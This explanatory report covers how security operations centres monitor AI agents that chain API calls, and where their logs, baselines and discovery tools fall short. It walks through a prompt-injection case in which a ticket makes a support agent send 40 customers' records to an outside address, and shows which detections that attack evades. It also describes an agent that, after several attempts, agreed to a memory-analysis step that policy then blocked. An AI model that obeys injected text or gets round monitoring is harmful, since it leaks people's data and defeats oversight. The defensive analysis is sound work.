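# Monitoring AI agents that chain API calls: what security operations centres can see, what they miss, and how to close the gap

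## How security teams detect intrusions and how an AI agent makes its calls

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and chooses at run time which tool to call next. A company that deploys one connects it to business systems, such as a ticket queue, a customer database and an email service, and the agent completes its task by calling several of them in turn. It does this through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data or actions from another. The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that protects these systems by watching the organisation's logs and alerts for attacks and responding to them. Agents are a difficult problem for a SOC because an agent can do harm through a series of calls, each of which it had permission to make.

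### How a SOC finds an intruder

*11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American non-profit research company MITRE, describes a SOC's work as monitoring, detection, analysis, response and recovery. A SOC works from logs, which are records a computer system keeps of its own events, such as logins, permission changes and API calls. Most organisations generate more logs than a SOC can process, so much of the skill is in choosing what to collect.

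Firewalls, login servers, cloud services and business applications forward their records to a security information and event management system (SIEM), so analysts seldom read logs on the machines that produced them. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, defines a SIEM in *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) as software that collects, centralises and analyses log data for cyber security. The SIEM has to translate the records into common field names and a common time before it can compare them, because one system may store the sender's network address under "src_ip" and another under "sourceAddress", and their clocks may run in different time zones.

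The SIEM then checks the translated records against rules and baselines. A rule is a stored query for a pattern defined in advance, such as the deletion of a log or the creation of a new administrator account. A behavioural baseline is a statistical model of an account's normal activity, against which the SIEM scores deviations. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* lists deviations such as a login on a public holiday, an account opening human-resources services it does not usually use, a large download, and "impossible travel", in which one user signs in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time elapsed.

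All of these can have innocent explanations, so a match only produces an alert, and an analyst has to check the surrounding records and decide whether anything is wrong. An alert triggered by harmless activity is a false positive, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert. If the rules are too sensitive, analysts get more alerts than they can handle and begin to miss real events, a condition known as alert fatigue. If the rules are not sensitive enough, real intrusions trigger no alert, and the team may wrongly conclude that it is safe. The Australian Signals Directorate considers too many alerts the more common problem, since security teams prefer to collect too much.

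Server logs leave out much of what happens on a laptop or workstation. To capture this activity, endpoint detection and response software runs on the machine itself and records processes (running programs) as they start. MITRE rates endpoint data as generally more informative than network traffic for both detecting and confirming intrusions.

Intruders who bring no malicious software of their own, a technique called living off the land, are hard for these systems to catch. Volt Typhoon, a group that has targeted critical infrastructure since mid-2021, relied almost exclusively on this technique. The group used ntdsutil, a legitimate administration program that comes with Windows, to copy the file that holds the hashed passwords of every account on the network. The Australian Signals Directorate still regards such behaviour as detectable because it departs from normal activity. Few people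 have any reason to copy the password file. An agent's misuse of its access may involve no such departure, because an agent whose job is to read customer records and send email does both all day.

### How an agent makes a call

A language model by itself only produces text. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that operate beyond human control, distinguishes the model from the orchestration layer. The orchestration layer is the software around the model that breaks a goal into sub-tasks, orders the tool calls and keeps the loop running.

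OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how the company's coding agent makes tool calls. The orchestration software sends the model a prompt, and the model either answers the user or requests a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a call, the software executes it, appends the output to the original prompt and queries the model again with the longer text. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer. According to OpenAI, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls this way in a single turn of conversation.

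The orchestration software, not the model, calls each API using credentials that the software holds, so the log at the other end records an ordinary request from an ordinary program. Bollinger and colleagues accordingly locate an agent's traces at two layers. Each reasoning step leaves an API call in the model provider's log, and each use of a tool leaves an event in the records of the organisation that runs the agent. When a vendor embeds the agent in a product, the vendor keeps the records of the model's steps and the customer sees only a filtered view of its own activity. Endpoint software on a machine where the agent runs can record the programs that the agent starts, but it records a call to a remote API as just another encrypted connection. The customer can't use endpoint software on the vendor's machines because it has no access to them.

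Developers can write a separate connection for each API, or they can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which a server offers tools to any compatible agent. The agent's software sends the request "tools/list" to learn which tools exist and "tools/call", with a tool name and arguments, to use one. The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own interpretation of the user's request. The project reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the same announcement, Austin Parker of honeycomb.io, a software-monitoring company, says agents make nearly 20% of the interactive queries his company handles each month.

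The July 2026 version of the protocol requires each web request to name the tool in a header, so a gateway can see which tool the agent is calling without opening the message body. It also removes sessions, so a server can no longer rely on the connection to relate one tool call to the next. To keep track of a cart, for example, a shopping-cart tool returns an identifier that the model must supply as an argument in later calls. Defenders therefore lose one ready-made way of grouping records, but Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) also standardises the names of trace fields that can follow a call downstream. The section on joining the records into one call graph covers these fields.

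Agents also call other agents. A customer-support application might have one agent for order status and another for refunds. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes the transfer between agents as a tool available to the model, with a name such as "transfer_to_refund_agent". OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes an alternative in which the main agent calls the specialist as a helper and stays responsible for the final answer. In both cases, business systems may receive requests from an agent that the user never addressed.

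### The refund example

Suppose that Maria, who works in customer support, asks an AI support agent to close ticket 4417 and send the refund letter. The work takes five calls:

- c1: the support agent reads the ticket.
- c2: the support agent reads one customer record.
- c3: the support agent hands over to a document agent.
- c4: the document agent reads a letter template.
- c5: the document agent sends an email to the address in the customer record.

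Nobody programmed this order. The model chose c2 after it received the result of c1, and on another run it might fetch the record twice or ask Maria a question first. The SOC may not see call c3 at all, because a hand-over inside one piece of orchestration software need not use any business API. Four different systems log the other four calls.

The contents of those logs depend on the agent's credentials. A service account is a non-human account that conventional software uses to run a fixed function, such as a nightly backup, and many organisations give the agent one. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request. It is usually long-lived, and anyone who holds it has the access it grants. An authorisation server issues an OAuth token, typically after a person has approved the access, and the token has a limited scope and an expiry time. Any key or token is a delegated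 credential when it lets an agent act with authority that a person or another system granted.

The trade publication SC Media points out that with a static key, the audit log may hold only "agent-service-account called expenses-api", with no trace of the user whose request led to the call. In the refund example, the email service would record that the document agent's account sent a message, but would not record Maria's name. If the agent uses Maria's own token instead, the log can contain her name but nothing to show that software sent the message. Tokens can name both the user and the agent, as the section on recording who acted for whom explains.

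Suppose instead that whoever wrote the ticket added a paragraph telling the reader to look up 40 customers and send their details to an outside address. If the agent complies, call c2 reads 40 records instead of one, and c5 goes to that address. In a prompt injection like this one, the agent reads some text and wrongly treats it as an instruction.

The loop makes the attack possible because the software appends the ticket to the same prompt that holds Maria's request, and the model has to work out whether to obey her words or the stranger's. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that client software validate tool results before passing them to the model and ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. Implementers don't have to follow either recommendation, and a customer's free-form complaint is hard to validate.

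Access controls do not block any of the five calls in either version, because the credentials permit them all. The support agent is allowed to read customer records because it cannot handle tickets without them. The document agent is allowed to send email outside the company because that is where customers are.

### The agent-call graph

Looked at singly, the calls hardly differ between the two versions. The difference lies in how they connect, and a graph is the natural way to write connections down. The agent-call graph of a task has people, agents and APIs as its nodes and three kinds of edge:

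- A **call edge** runs from the agent that makes a request to the API or agent that receives it. It carries the details of the request, such as the time, the credential and the number of records returned.
- A **delegation edge** runs from a party that grants authority to the party that acts on it.
- A **data-flow edge** runs from the API that returned a value to the API that later received that value in another call.

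The first two can occur separately, although Maria's agent both calls the document agent and passes authority to it. If the document agent sends the email under a broad service account of its own, c3 is still a call, but the authority behind c5 comes from whoever set up that account, not from Maria. The delegation chain is the ordered list of parties through which authority passed from the person to the agent that made a call. For c5 in the refund example, the chain is Maria, then the support agent, then the document agent.

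The two versions of the task, edge by edge, look like this:

| Edge | Harmless version | Harmful version |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Maria → support agent → document agent | the same |
| Call c1 | support agent → ticket system | the same |
| Call c2 | support agent → customer database, 1 record | the same edge, 40 records |
| Call c3 | support agent → document agent | the same |
| Call c4 | document agent → template store | the same |
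| Call c5 | document agent → email service | the same |
| Data flow: whom to look up | ticket system → customer database | the same edge, 40 customers |
| Data flow: text of the email | template store and customer database → email service | the same edges, 40 customers' details |
| Data flow: recipient's address | **customer database → email service** | **ticket system → email service** |

The harmless and harmful versions have the same nodes, delegations and five calls, and differ in only one edge. In the harmless version, the recipient's address in the email at c5 comes from the customer database at c2, which the company controls. In the harmful version, the address comes from the ticket at c1, and anyone who can open a ticket controls what it contains.

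The number of records read in c2 also differs, and a baseline might catch it. This is weaker evidence, because an agent that also compiles weekly reports will have legitimate reasons to read forty records, and an attacker who targets only one victim need not raise the count at all. A rule against emailing outside addresses would work even less well, because it would flag every refund letter.

Unfortunately, systems are least likely to record the edge that moved, the data-flow edge. Each API can log the call it received, and a good token can record the delegation, but the value that passes from c1 to c5 travels through the model. The protocol treats that value as an ordinary string in one result and an ordinary argument in a later call, as the Model Context Protocol specification notes of identifiers that tools return. Nothing in the messages marks the two as the same value. An analyst has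 to recover the edge by comparing what earlier calls returned with what later calls sent, which is possible only if the logs kept both.

### Detection coverage

How much of this a given SOC would catch depends on its coverage, a term security teams use in several senses. The Australian Signals Directorate uses it to mean the share of systems whose logs are collected. An organisation that forwards logs from 10 of its 12 Active Directory servers, the machines that manage Windows accounts, has 83% coverage and a blind spot on the other two.

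The figure overstates how well the logs cover agents' tasks. The refund task touches four systems, and the whole graph is available only if all four forward their logs. Suppose a company has twelve business systems, ten of which feed the SIEM, and an agent's task uses four of the twelve at random. The chance that all four are among the ten is 210/495, or about 42%, and it falls as a task uses more systems.

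Collection is also only the beginning. Detection coverage, in the sense that matters here, is the share of agent activity of concern that is recorded, attributable and examined by a detection known to work. With whole tasks as the unit of count:

coverage = (tasks of concern that pass all three tests) / (all tasks of concern)

A task passes the recording test if records of its calls reached the SOC. It passes the attribution test if those records are enough to identify the person and the agents behind the calls. It passes the examination test if a detection runs over the records and somebody has shown, on a trial case, that the detection fires. Even a sensible-looking rule does not count if nobody has run it against the harmful refund.

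A task must pass all three, so coverage is the product of the three shares. Take the 42% above, and suppose that half of the recorded tasks are attributable and that a proven detection examines half of those. Coverage is then about 11%, even though the company could truthfully report collecting logs from 83% of its systems. The two halves are invented, and real organisations will differ. The total number of tasks is harder to establish than any of the shares, because it includes tasks run by agents the security team doesn't know about.

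## How agent activity differs from that of people and service accounts

Security teams built most of their detections for people and service accounts. A person signs in, works for some hours on whatever the job requires, and signs out. A service account repeats one function. An AI agent varies its work as a person does, but it works at a program's speed and at any hour. Existing detections therefore tend to fail on agents, with some never firing and others firing on almost everything an agent does.

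| Property | Person | Service account | AI agent | Detection that relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of identity | One account for years, in one place at a time | One account on known servers | Often someone else's account; a copy of the agent may last for a single task | Impossible travel |
| Predictability of the call sequence | Varies within the habits of a job | Fixed in code | The model chooses it at run time | New destination for a service account |
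| Speed and hours | Human speed, mostly working hours | Machine speed, on a schedule | Machine speed, whenever a request arrives | Unusual hours |
| Simultaneous sessions | A few | A known number | As many as there are tasks | Volume thresholds |
| Source of the decision to act | The person's judgement | Code that somebody wrote and reviewed | A model's response to a prompt, which may include text from strangers | Checks for changed code |
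| Who answers for it | The person | The team that owns the software | Unclear: the user, the developer, the administrator or the vendor | The analyst's call to the account holder |

### Location and hours

Impossible-travel rules treat each account as one person, who can be in only one place at a time. *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in*, a rule from the SIEM vendor Elastic, fires when one user signs in to Microsoft's login service from two places at least 500 km apart within 90 minutes, at an implied speed of 800 km/h or more. The rule counts only interactive sign-ins, because background software that renews tokens often connects through cloud regions far from the user. Microsoft's own detection similarly ignores addresses that belong to cloud providers or VPN services.

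Suppose Maria signs in from Dublin and an AI support agent then uses her token from a data centre in Virginia. If the SOC has exempted cloud addresses from its location alerts, the agent triggers no alert, but neither does a thief who uses a copy of her token from a rented cloud server. If the SOC removes the exemption, it gets alerts about Maria whenever the agent uses her token.

Elastic's rule *Entra ID OAuth User Impersonation to Microsoft Graph* is designed to detect stolen sessions. It fires when a user signs in and the same session then reaches Microsoft Graph, an API for company data such as mail and files, from a second network address. This pattern is useful evidence of theft where only people use the accounts, but an agent the user has approved could also produce it by working within the user's session from a vendor's cloud. Exempting the vendor's addresses would prevent these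 false alarms, but it would also exempt an attacker who has gained control of the agent.

Rules that flag activity at unusual hours can gradually become less effective when an agent uses a person's account. If incoming tickets start Maria's agent at three in the morning, her account raises alerts for the first few nights. A baseline that updates continuously will soon treat night work as normal for her, and the rule will then miss a thief who signs in with her password at that hour.

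### Destinations and volumes

A conventional service account calls a short list of systems, so a call to a new one is suspicious. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, note that an engineer can list a service's possible calls by reading its code, but cannot do this for an agent. An agent with thirty tools may need some of them only once a month, so an alert on new destinations would fire the first time it uses each one. The same alert would miss an attacker who stays within the tools the agent uses daily.

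Behaviour may not distinguish an agent from a script. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, paired an agent with an ordinary program that ran the same script through the same shell and made connections in the same pattern. Only the remote service differed, so a rule that used behaviour alone had to flag both or miss the agent.

It is hard for the SOC to set one volume threshold that suits both people and agents. A clerk might open a few dozen customer records an hour, while several copies of an agent, each working on its own ticket, might open thousands. If the SOC sets the threshold for the clerk, the agents will trigger alerts all day, but if it sets a threshold high enough for the agents, a human thief using the same account can take thousands of records unnoticed. Refused requests are also hard to interpret, because a burst of them can mean that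 an intruder is probing for access or that an agent is retrying. Oswal and Cadeddu say that a person who gets a refusal reads the error and stops, while an agent may keep retrying, but they work for a company that builds controls for agents and report no measurements.

Behavioural baselines produce many false alarms even without agents. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated an organisation of 200 people and 23 services, modelled on Google's published infrastructure, and ran several kinds of detection over about 415,000 events a day. The baselines, which flagged new combinations and unusual volumes for each person, device and service, found 56% of the attacks but produced 317 false positives a day. When limited to ten false positives a day, they found 7%. *Detecting Shadow AI* puts the time an analyst spends on one false positive at a few minutes.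 At five minutes each, 317 would take more than 26 hours.

In the same simulation, correlation rules with exceptions for accounts that triggered them harmlessly did better, finding 52% of attacks within the limit of ten. Such exceptions are less suitable for an agent because its harmless and harmful calls come from the same account. Canale's simulation had unusually complete logs, and the monitored accounts belonged to people and conventional services. Agents would probably worsen the baselines' results by adding new combinations and large swings in volume, but the simulation did not measure their effect.

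### Who decided, and who answers

A service account's behaviour normally changes because someone changed its code, and a SOC can check for that. One of Canale's simulated attacks, for example, involves a program built from unreviewed source code. An agent can behave differently after reading a paragraph in a ticket, even though its code and permissions stay the same, so a check for code changes would miss it.

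When an alert concerns a person, the analyst can call them and ask about it. In the harmful version of the refund example, Maria would truthfully answer that she had asked the agent to close ticket 4417, and she would know nothing about the forty customers whose records it read. The developer who chose the agent's tools, the administrator who granted its credential and the vendor that supplied the model didn't decide to read those records either.

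*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) argues that agents are inherently no more anonymous than people, since they use many of the same accounts and networks and leave many of the same records. Tracing them is difficult because different parties hold the evidence. The service that an agent harms has records of the actions and network addresses, while the model vendor has records of the session and the customer account behind it, and there is no efficient way to match the two. The same difficulty arises with human attackers. Tracing agents within one company should be easier, because the company can decide what its own agents' credentials and logs contain.

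### The refund example under these detections

The table below shows how each detection responds to the two versions of Maria's task. Detections on Maria's account apply if the agents use her token, and detections on service accounts apply if the agents have their own accounts.

| Detection | Harmless version | Harmful version |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible travel, ignoring cloud addresses | no alert | no alert |
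| Impossible travel, counting cloud addresses | alert | alert |
| Maria's session from a second address | alert | alert |
| Unusual hours, request at 3 p.m. | no alert | no alert |
| Unusual hours, ticket starts the agent at 3 a.m. | alert | alert |
| New destination, by API | no alert | no alert |
| New destination, by recipient's address | alert for each new customer | alert |
| Records read per day | no alert | no alert |
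| Records read per call | no alert | **alert** |
| Changed code | no alert | no alert |
| Call to Maria | she confirms the request | she confirms the request |

Only the number of records per call distinguishes the versions. The daily count does not, because the extra records fall within normal daily variation. Suppose the support agent reads an average of 300 records a day, with a standard deviation of 50, and the SIEM raises an alert at three standard deviations above the mean, or 450 records. The harmful version brings the total on an average day to 339, which is too low to trigger the alert.

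The agent can evade a check on the number of records per call by reading the forty records one at a time. The task then contains 44 calls instead of five, which would be a clear sign if the SOC knew which calls belonged to the task. But a database log that holds only the account name and the time doesn't distinguish these calls from those of every other task running at that moment.

### Why the same call can be harmless or harmful

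In some attacks, no single call looks unusual. Suppose a manager asks the support agent for a report on forty late refunds, and the agent sends the customer database one request for those forty customers' records. The harmful ticket could cause the agent to send the same request with the same credential. The two entries in the database's log would differ only in their times.

The difference is who supplied the list. The manager has the right to see those records and the person who wrote the ticket doesn't, but the agent's credential works for either person's request. Security researchers call this a confused deputy, which means an intermediary that uses its authority for someone who lacks it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, proposes that before permitting a call, systems consult both a delegation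 graph and a provenance graph, which records where content came from. These graphs correspond to the delegation edges and data-flow edges in the agent-call graph.

Access controls usually check only the delegation graph. Oswal and Cadeddu want them to check the call's arguments too, since permission to use an email service doesn't determine whom the agent may email. That would stop many harmful calls, but not the database request above, because its arguments match those of the manager's report.

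Knowing where an instruction came from does not always show whether an agent should have followed it. A support agent's job is to act on what customers write, so if a customer's ticket asks for a copy of her own letter, the agent is right to email it, even though the request came from outside the organisation. The SOC needs to know both the source of an instruction and whether that source may request the particular action, and a baseline contains neither.

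### How many organisations can tell agents from people

In a January 2026 online survey of 228 IT and security professionals, only 32% said they could "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from those of humans (Baron, 2026, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*). The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, ran the survey. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for it and helped to write the questions.

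The other 68% became the headline, and the wording became stronger as it spread. A Cloud Security Alliance press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), dropped the word "very". ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* changed "organizations" to "workers" and "cannot clearly distinguish" to "can't identify". The 68% would include anyone who could tell the two apart fairly well, and might include some of the 18% of respondents who reported using no agents.

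In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the underlying context or initiator (44% somewhat, 25% strongly). Both results can be true, because an analyst may be able to trace an action after an hour's work without recognising it immediately. Respondents may also have been optimistic.

Baron's figures on accounts help explain the confusion. When asked how an agent's identity usually appears when it acts, 43% of respondents named shared service accounts, 36% a dedicated identity for the agent, and 31% a human user's identity (respondents could give several answers). They also disagreed on who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. Security or IT teams were the most common answer at 28%, followed by developers at 25%. Only 6% named the user who had started the task, and 15% were unsure.

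Strata, another identity vendor, funded the other survey and helped write its questions. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that 28% of the 285 IT and security professionals surveyed in September and October 2025 could reliably trace agents' actions "to a human or system" in all environments. Another 46% could do so in some environments, 9% could not at all, and 16% were unsure.

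Strata describes the same 28% as able to trace actions back to a "human sponsor", which is a stronger claim. A company that can trace an email to the document agent's service account may not know that Maria was involved, so the share that can name the person may be lower than 28%.

If the respondents were random samples, the margins of error would be about six percentage points for the 68% and five for the 28%. But the alliance describes them only as professionals from organisations of various sizes and locations, and people who choose to answer a survey about agent security may differ from their peers. They also rated themselves and were not tested on whether they could identify an agent's activity in a log. Both sponsors sell products that address the problem they asked about.

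Among the few hundred professionals surveyed, many doubted that they could attribute agents' actions, and shared or borrowed accounts were common. The figures on accounts are probably more reliable than those on confidence, because respondents can look up how accounts are arranged. Neither survey can establish the proportions for industry as a whole, and the two together do not show a trend because their questions differed.

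### Agents as insiders, or as service accounts with more variance

Some security specialists think that SOCs already have most of the methods they need. Organisations have monitored their staff for decades to manage insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access will misuse it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argues that a model with privileged access and the ability to act against its organisation's wishes poses a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of a human insider. It calls for government to extend its existing measures, such as continuous monitoring, to models in high-stakes work. *When AI agents go rogue*, by Earnest (2026), who markets behavioural analytics software for OpenText, draws the same comparison and recommends a separate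 baseline for each agent.

Agents and insiders look similar in the logs. In both cases, the login succeeds and the software is approved, so the SOC has to judge what the account does with its access. The comparison works less well for causes. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that traditional insider threats depend on human motivation and limited attention, neither of which constrains an agent. An agent's logs have no equivalent to evidence of a grievance or an employee's fear of dismissal. The harmful refund also began with an outsider who had no access. The insider comparison fits better when the agent's own goals have diverged from its organisation's, which is the case that concerns Pistillo and colleagues.

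Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) rejects the service account label because an agent acts for a person and text can manipulate it. It argues, however, that the existing tools for powerful accounts still apply, including short-lived access, recorded sessions and minimal permissions. Okta, which sells such tools, describes a test in which an agent investigated a server. The model declined to read the password file but, after a few attempts, agreed to analyse the memory of a running program, which an operating system policy then blocked. Such limits work however much the agent's behaviour varies, and they reduce the range of actions that a baseline of normal behaviour has to cover.

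How much a given agent varies is an empirical question. Earnest says that agents are too unpredictable for lists of allowed actions, yet predictable enough for individual baselines. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured this by giving six models 19 tasks, ten times each, for 1,140 runs in all. For any two runs of a task, he counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of tool names into the other:

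similarity = 1 − (number of changes) / (length of the longer list)

If Maria's agents fetch the customer record twice in one run, that run's list has six calls instead of five. The two lists differ by one insertion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Yagubyan found an average similarity of 0.87 across all tasks. He used a stricter measure for arguments, the share of name-and-value pairs that matched at each step, and the average was 0.69. When requests were ambiguous, the averages fell to 0.79 for the order of tools and 0.52 for arguments.

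These results support baselines built on the order in which an agent calls its tools, at least for clear tasks. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that learns such a baseline from tool calls collected at a gateway, without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. The section on writing detections covers that approach. Real agents will vary more than Yagubyan's did, because he repeated identical requests with simulated tools, whereas a support agent gets a different ticket each time. His models also date from 2024 and 2025.

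A baseline of this kind would miss the harmful refund in the example, because the same five tools run in the same order as in the normal run, giving a similarity of exactly 1. The harmless run that fetched a record twice scores lower. If the agent instead read the forty records in separate calls, the similarity would fall to 0.11 and the baseline would catch it. Yagubyan found that differences in arguments did not predict failed tasks and called them benign, but he tested no attacks, and the harm in the refund example comes entirely from the arguments.

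A baseline is therefore most useful for an agent with a fixed job, a small set of tools and its own account. The document agent would qualify because it only reads templates and sends letters, so a call to the payroll system would be a real anomaly. If it shared an account with the support agent, the baseline would cover both jobs and more activity would look normal. The SOC would also have to relearn the baseline whenever the developers changed the model. In Yagubyan's tests, Llama 3.3 averaged 3.3 different tool sequences per task, against 1.6 for GPT-4.1.

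A baseline of normal activity is far less informative for a general assistant that takes any request from any employee, or for a coding agent with command-line access. These agents use so many tools in so many sequences that a baseline would flag either nearly every task or almost none. Even for the document agent, the baseline covers only which tools it uses, in what order and how often, so it would not detect a letter sent to the wrong address.

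## Finding the agents and the credentials they hold

Suppose an employee named Tom installs an AI agent on his laptop and gives it his own key to the customer database. The database then records everything the agent reads under Tom's name. Until the SOC knows that Tom has an agent, it will treat the agent's work as his and judge it by rules meant for people. *The Agentic Pulse*, a report by Token Security, which sells agent discovery, found that 68.6% of the agents in its customers' environments were on employees' own machines. The SOC also needs a list of agents to calculate what share of them its detections cover.

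Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) describes a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals, which Token Security paid for and helped to write. Of the respondents, 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. The press release treats this as contradicting the 68% who were highly confident in their visibility. Both can be true, because an organisation that searches well will find agents it had missed, and one that found none may not have looked. Unknown agents most often turned up in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on platforms that host custom assistants (47%), so searching only one place is unlikely to find them all.

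### Consent grants and connected applications

When an employee uses OAuth to connect an agent to company data, the identity provider, which manages the company's logins, often records the consent. AdminDroid's *Export all enterprise apps and their assigned permission in Microsoft Entra* describes what administrators can see for each application in Entra, Microsoft's identity provider: its permissions, who granted them, and whether they are "delegated" (the application acts for a signed-in user) or "application" (it acts on its own authority). Splunk's *Azure AD OAuth Application Consent Granted By User*, a SIEM rule, detects each new consent by a user, so the SOC can ask about the application soon afterwards.

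The list does not show which applications are agents, or who holds their tokens now. Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* describes a breach at Vercel, a cloud hosting company. An employee adopted an AI tool with excessive OAuth permissions, and credential-stealing malware later compromised the tool's vendor. The trusted token then gave the attackers a path into internal systems. A review of consents might have caught the excessive permissions but not the theft, because the tool's entry would have looked the same before and after it.

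Agents that do not use OAuth do not appear in the list of OAuth consents. Token Security reports that 51% of external actions by "agentic chatbots" use hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. These chatbots are custom assistants, such as OpenAI's custom GPTs, that users have connected to company systems. The vendor drew the figure from its own customers and gives no sample size or method. If it held elsewhere, a review of OAuth consents would miss about half of these actions. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, says that a hard-coded key is the fastest way to get a demonstration working and that most business users do not understand OAuth.

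Business applications that vendors run online (software as a service, or SaaS) also keep lists of connected applications. These can include consents that employees gave directly to the SaaS product, which the identity provider may not have recorded. The lists can still miss keys. For example, Atlassian, which makes Jira for tracking work and Confluence for documents, lets MCP clients connect through a consent screen in the browser or with a personal API token. The token needs no consent screen and, according to Atlassian, gives the agent's tools the same permissions as the token's owner. The SOC therefore needs the product's list of API tokens as well as its list of connected applications.

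### Network traffic and platform registers

The SOC can also look for traffic to model providers, usually with a web proxy that matches connections against a catalogue of known services. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that Microsoft's catalogue has more than 31,000 applications but cannot reveal any that are not listed. For example, an employee can reach a model through a relay, a server that forwards requests under an unfamiliar domain name. Even when the proxy recognises the provider, it does not show which program opened the connection, so an approved application and an unapproved script look alike. It also misses models that run locally on a laptop, and traffic from laptops outside the company network unless they have their own proxy software.

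Agent platforms keep their own registers, which are often the most detailed source. Microsoft's register lists agents built with its own Copilot Studio and Foundry, as well as Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and administrators can query many agents' authentication settings and tools. Microsoft shows Copilot Studio agents only to customers who have particular licences and have opted in. Registers also don't cover agents that developers code themselves and run on general-purpose servers, which Token Security says make up 81% of its customers' cloud agents.

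Microsoft finds agents on employees' computers by searching for a list of named products, so it would not find a script that Tom wrote himself. Microsoft says the search covers more than 20 agents on Windows and macOS. The search also shows whether an agent approves its own actions automatically. Each combination of user, device and agent type counts as one agent, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders for one user on one laptop is a single entry.

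### Finding agents that are not products

*Detecting Shadow AI* looked for such scripts as well as commercial agents. It sorts its targets into nine classes: command-line coding agents, desktop agents, code editors built around AI, assistants inside other editors, software that runs models locally, browsers with agents, development frameworks, home-made agents, and supporting infrastructure such as MCP servers. It also distinguishes six kinds of trace. The table shows the traces two agents left on the same computer.

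| Kind of trace | Claude Code | Home-made Python agent |
|---|---|---|
| Software identity | claude.exe in its usual folder | only python.exe |
| Running processes | starts command shells | starts a command shell |
| Network | connects to Anthropic's API | connects to Anthropic's API |
| Installation | editor extension, package and launcher | none |
| Configuration | settings and data folders | none |
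| History | recent activity in its project history | none |

A list of installed software would include Claude Code but not the home-made agent, which is a short text file that Python runs.

The study's open-source program, Agent Detector, scans a Windows computer every hour. Its six collectors read the running processes, the open network connections, the cache of recently resolved domain names, Windows' traces of recently run programs, installed software and configuration files, and environment variables (settings that programs inherit). It compares the results with a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services. It shows users of unapproved agents a notice that they must acknowledge, but it does not block anything, read prompts or record key values.

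A generic rule covers agents that are not in the catalogue. It flags a process that connects to a language model and has started a shell or interpreter (a program that runs commands or scripts), either directly or through another program it started. The rule requires a connection to a language model because, as the previous section explained, an ordinary script can behave exactly like an agent. To check for that connection, Agent Detector has to identify the service from its network address. It either looks for a matching name in the computer's cache or checks whether the address is in a range that the provider reserves for its API, as Anthropic does.

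The second condition excludes agents whose tools run inside their own process. An agent like Maria's, which only calls APIs, may never start a shell. Agent Detector has another rule for any non-browser program that connects to a model, but it gives the result low confidence unless the address is reserved for the model service.

The researchers tested Agent Detector on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads, repeating the tests five times. Most of the agents kept a connection open to a real AI service and sent a harmless command to a shell every five seconds. The harmless workloads included three scripts that did the same but contacted other services, and routine developer tasks such as installing a package. The researchers also tested three simpler detectors. The table counts a detection if it occurred in most of the runs.

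| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreter with a web connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with a web connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The perfect score overstates how well Agent Detector would work in practice. It found two of the agents in only three of five runs, and it found 11 of the 12 when the researchers repeated the tests with administrator rights. Because there were so few agents, the 95% confidence interval for the perfect score runs from 74% to 100%. The researchers had also corrected the program after earlier versions flagged one of these harmless workloads and missed four of these agents, so those cases were no longer independent tests.

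Timing is a larger problem. Every scan in the main tests ran within about half a minute of the agent's start, when the name of the AI service was usually still in the cache. In a separate experiment, agents kept connections open for six minutes to four providers that share network addresses with unrelated websites. Agent Detector stopped identifying OpenAI's within the first minute and could not identify any of them after 295 seconds. An hourly scan therefore has at most about an 8% chance (5 minutes in 60) of identifying such a connection if it stays open for an hour, unless a program looks up the name again.

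The researchers also ran Agent Detector 40 times against an agent that connected to Anthropic intermittently, and it detected the agent in 15 scans (38%). If the agent worked this way for eight hours and was scanned hourly, the chance of missing it every time would be 0.62⁸, or about 2%, assuming the scans were independent. A script that runs once for five seconds has about a 1 in 720 chance of running during an hourly scan. Agent Detector also missed an agent that used an unlisted relay and one that ran in a Linux virtual machine on the laptop.

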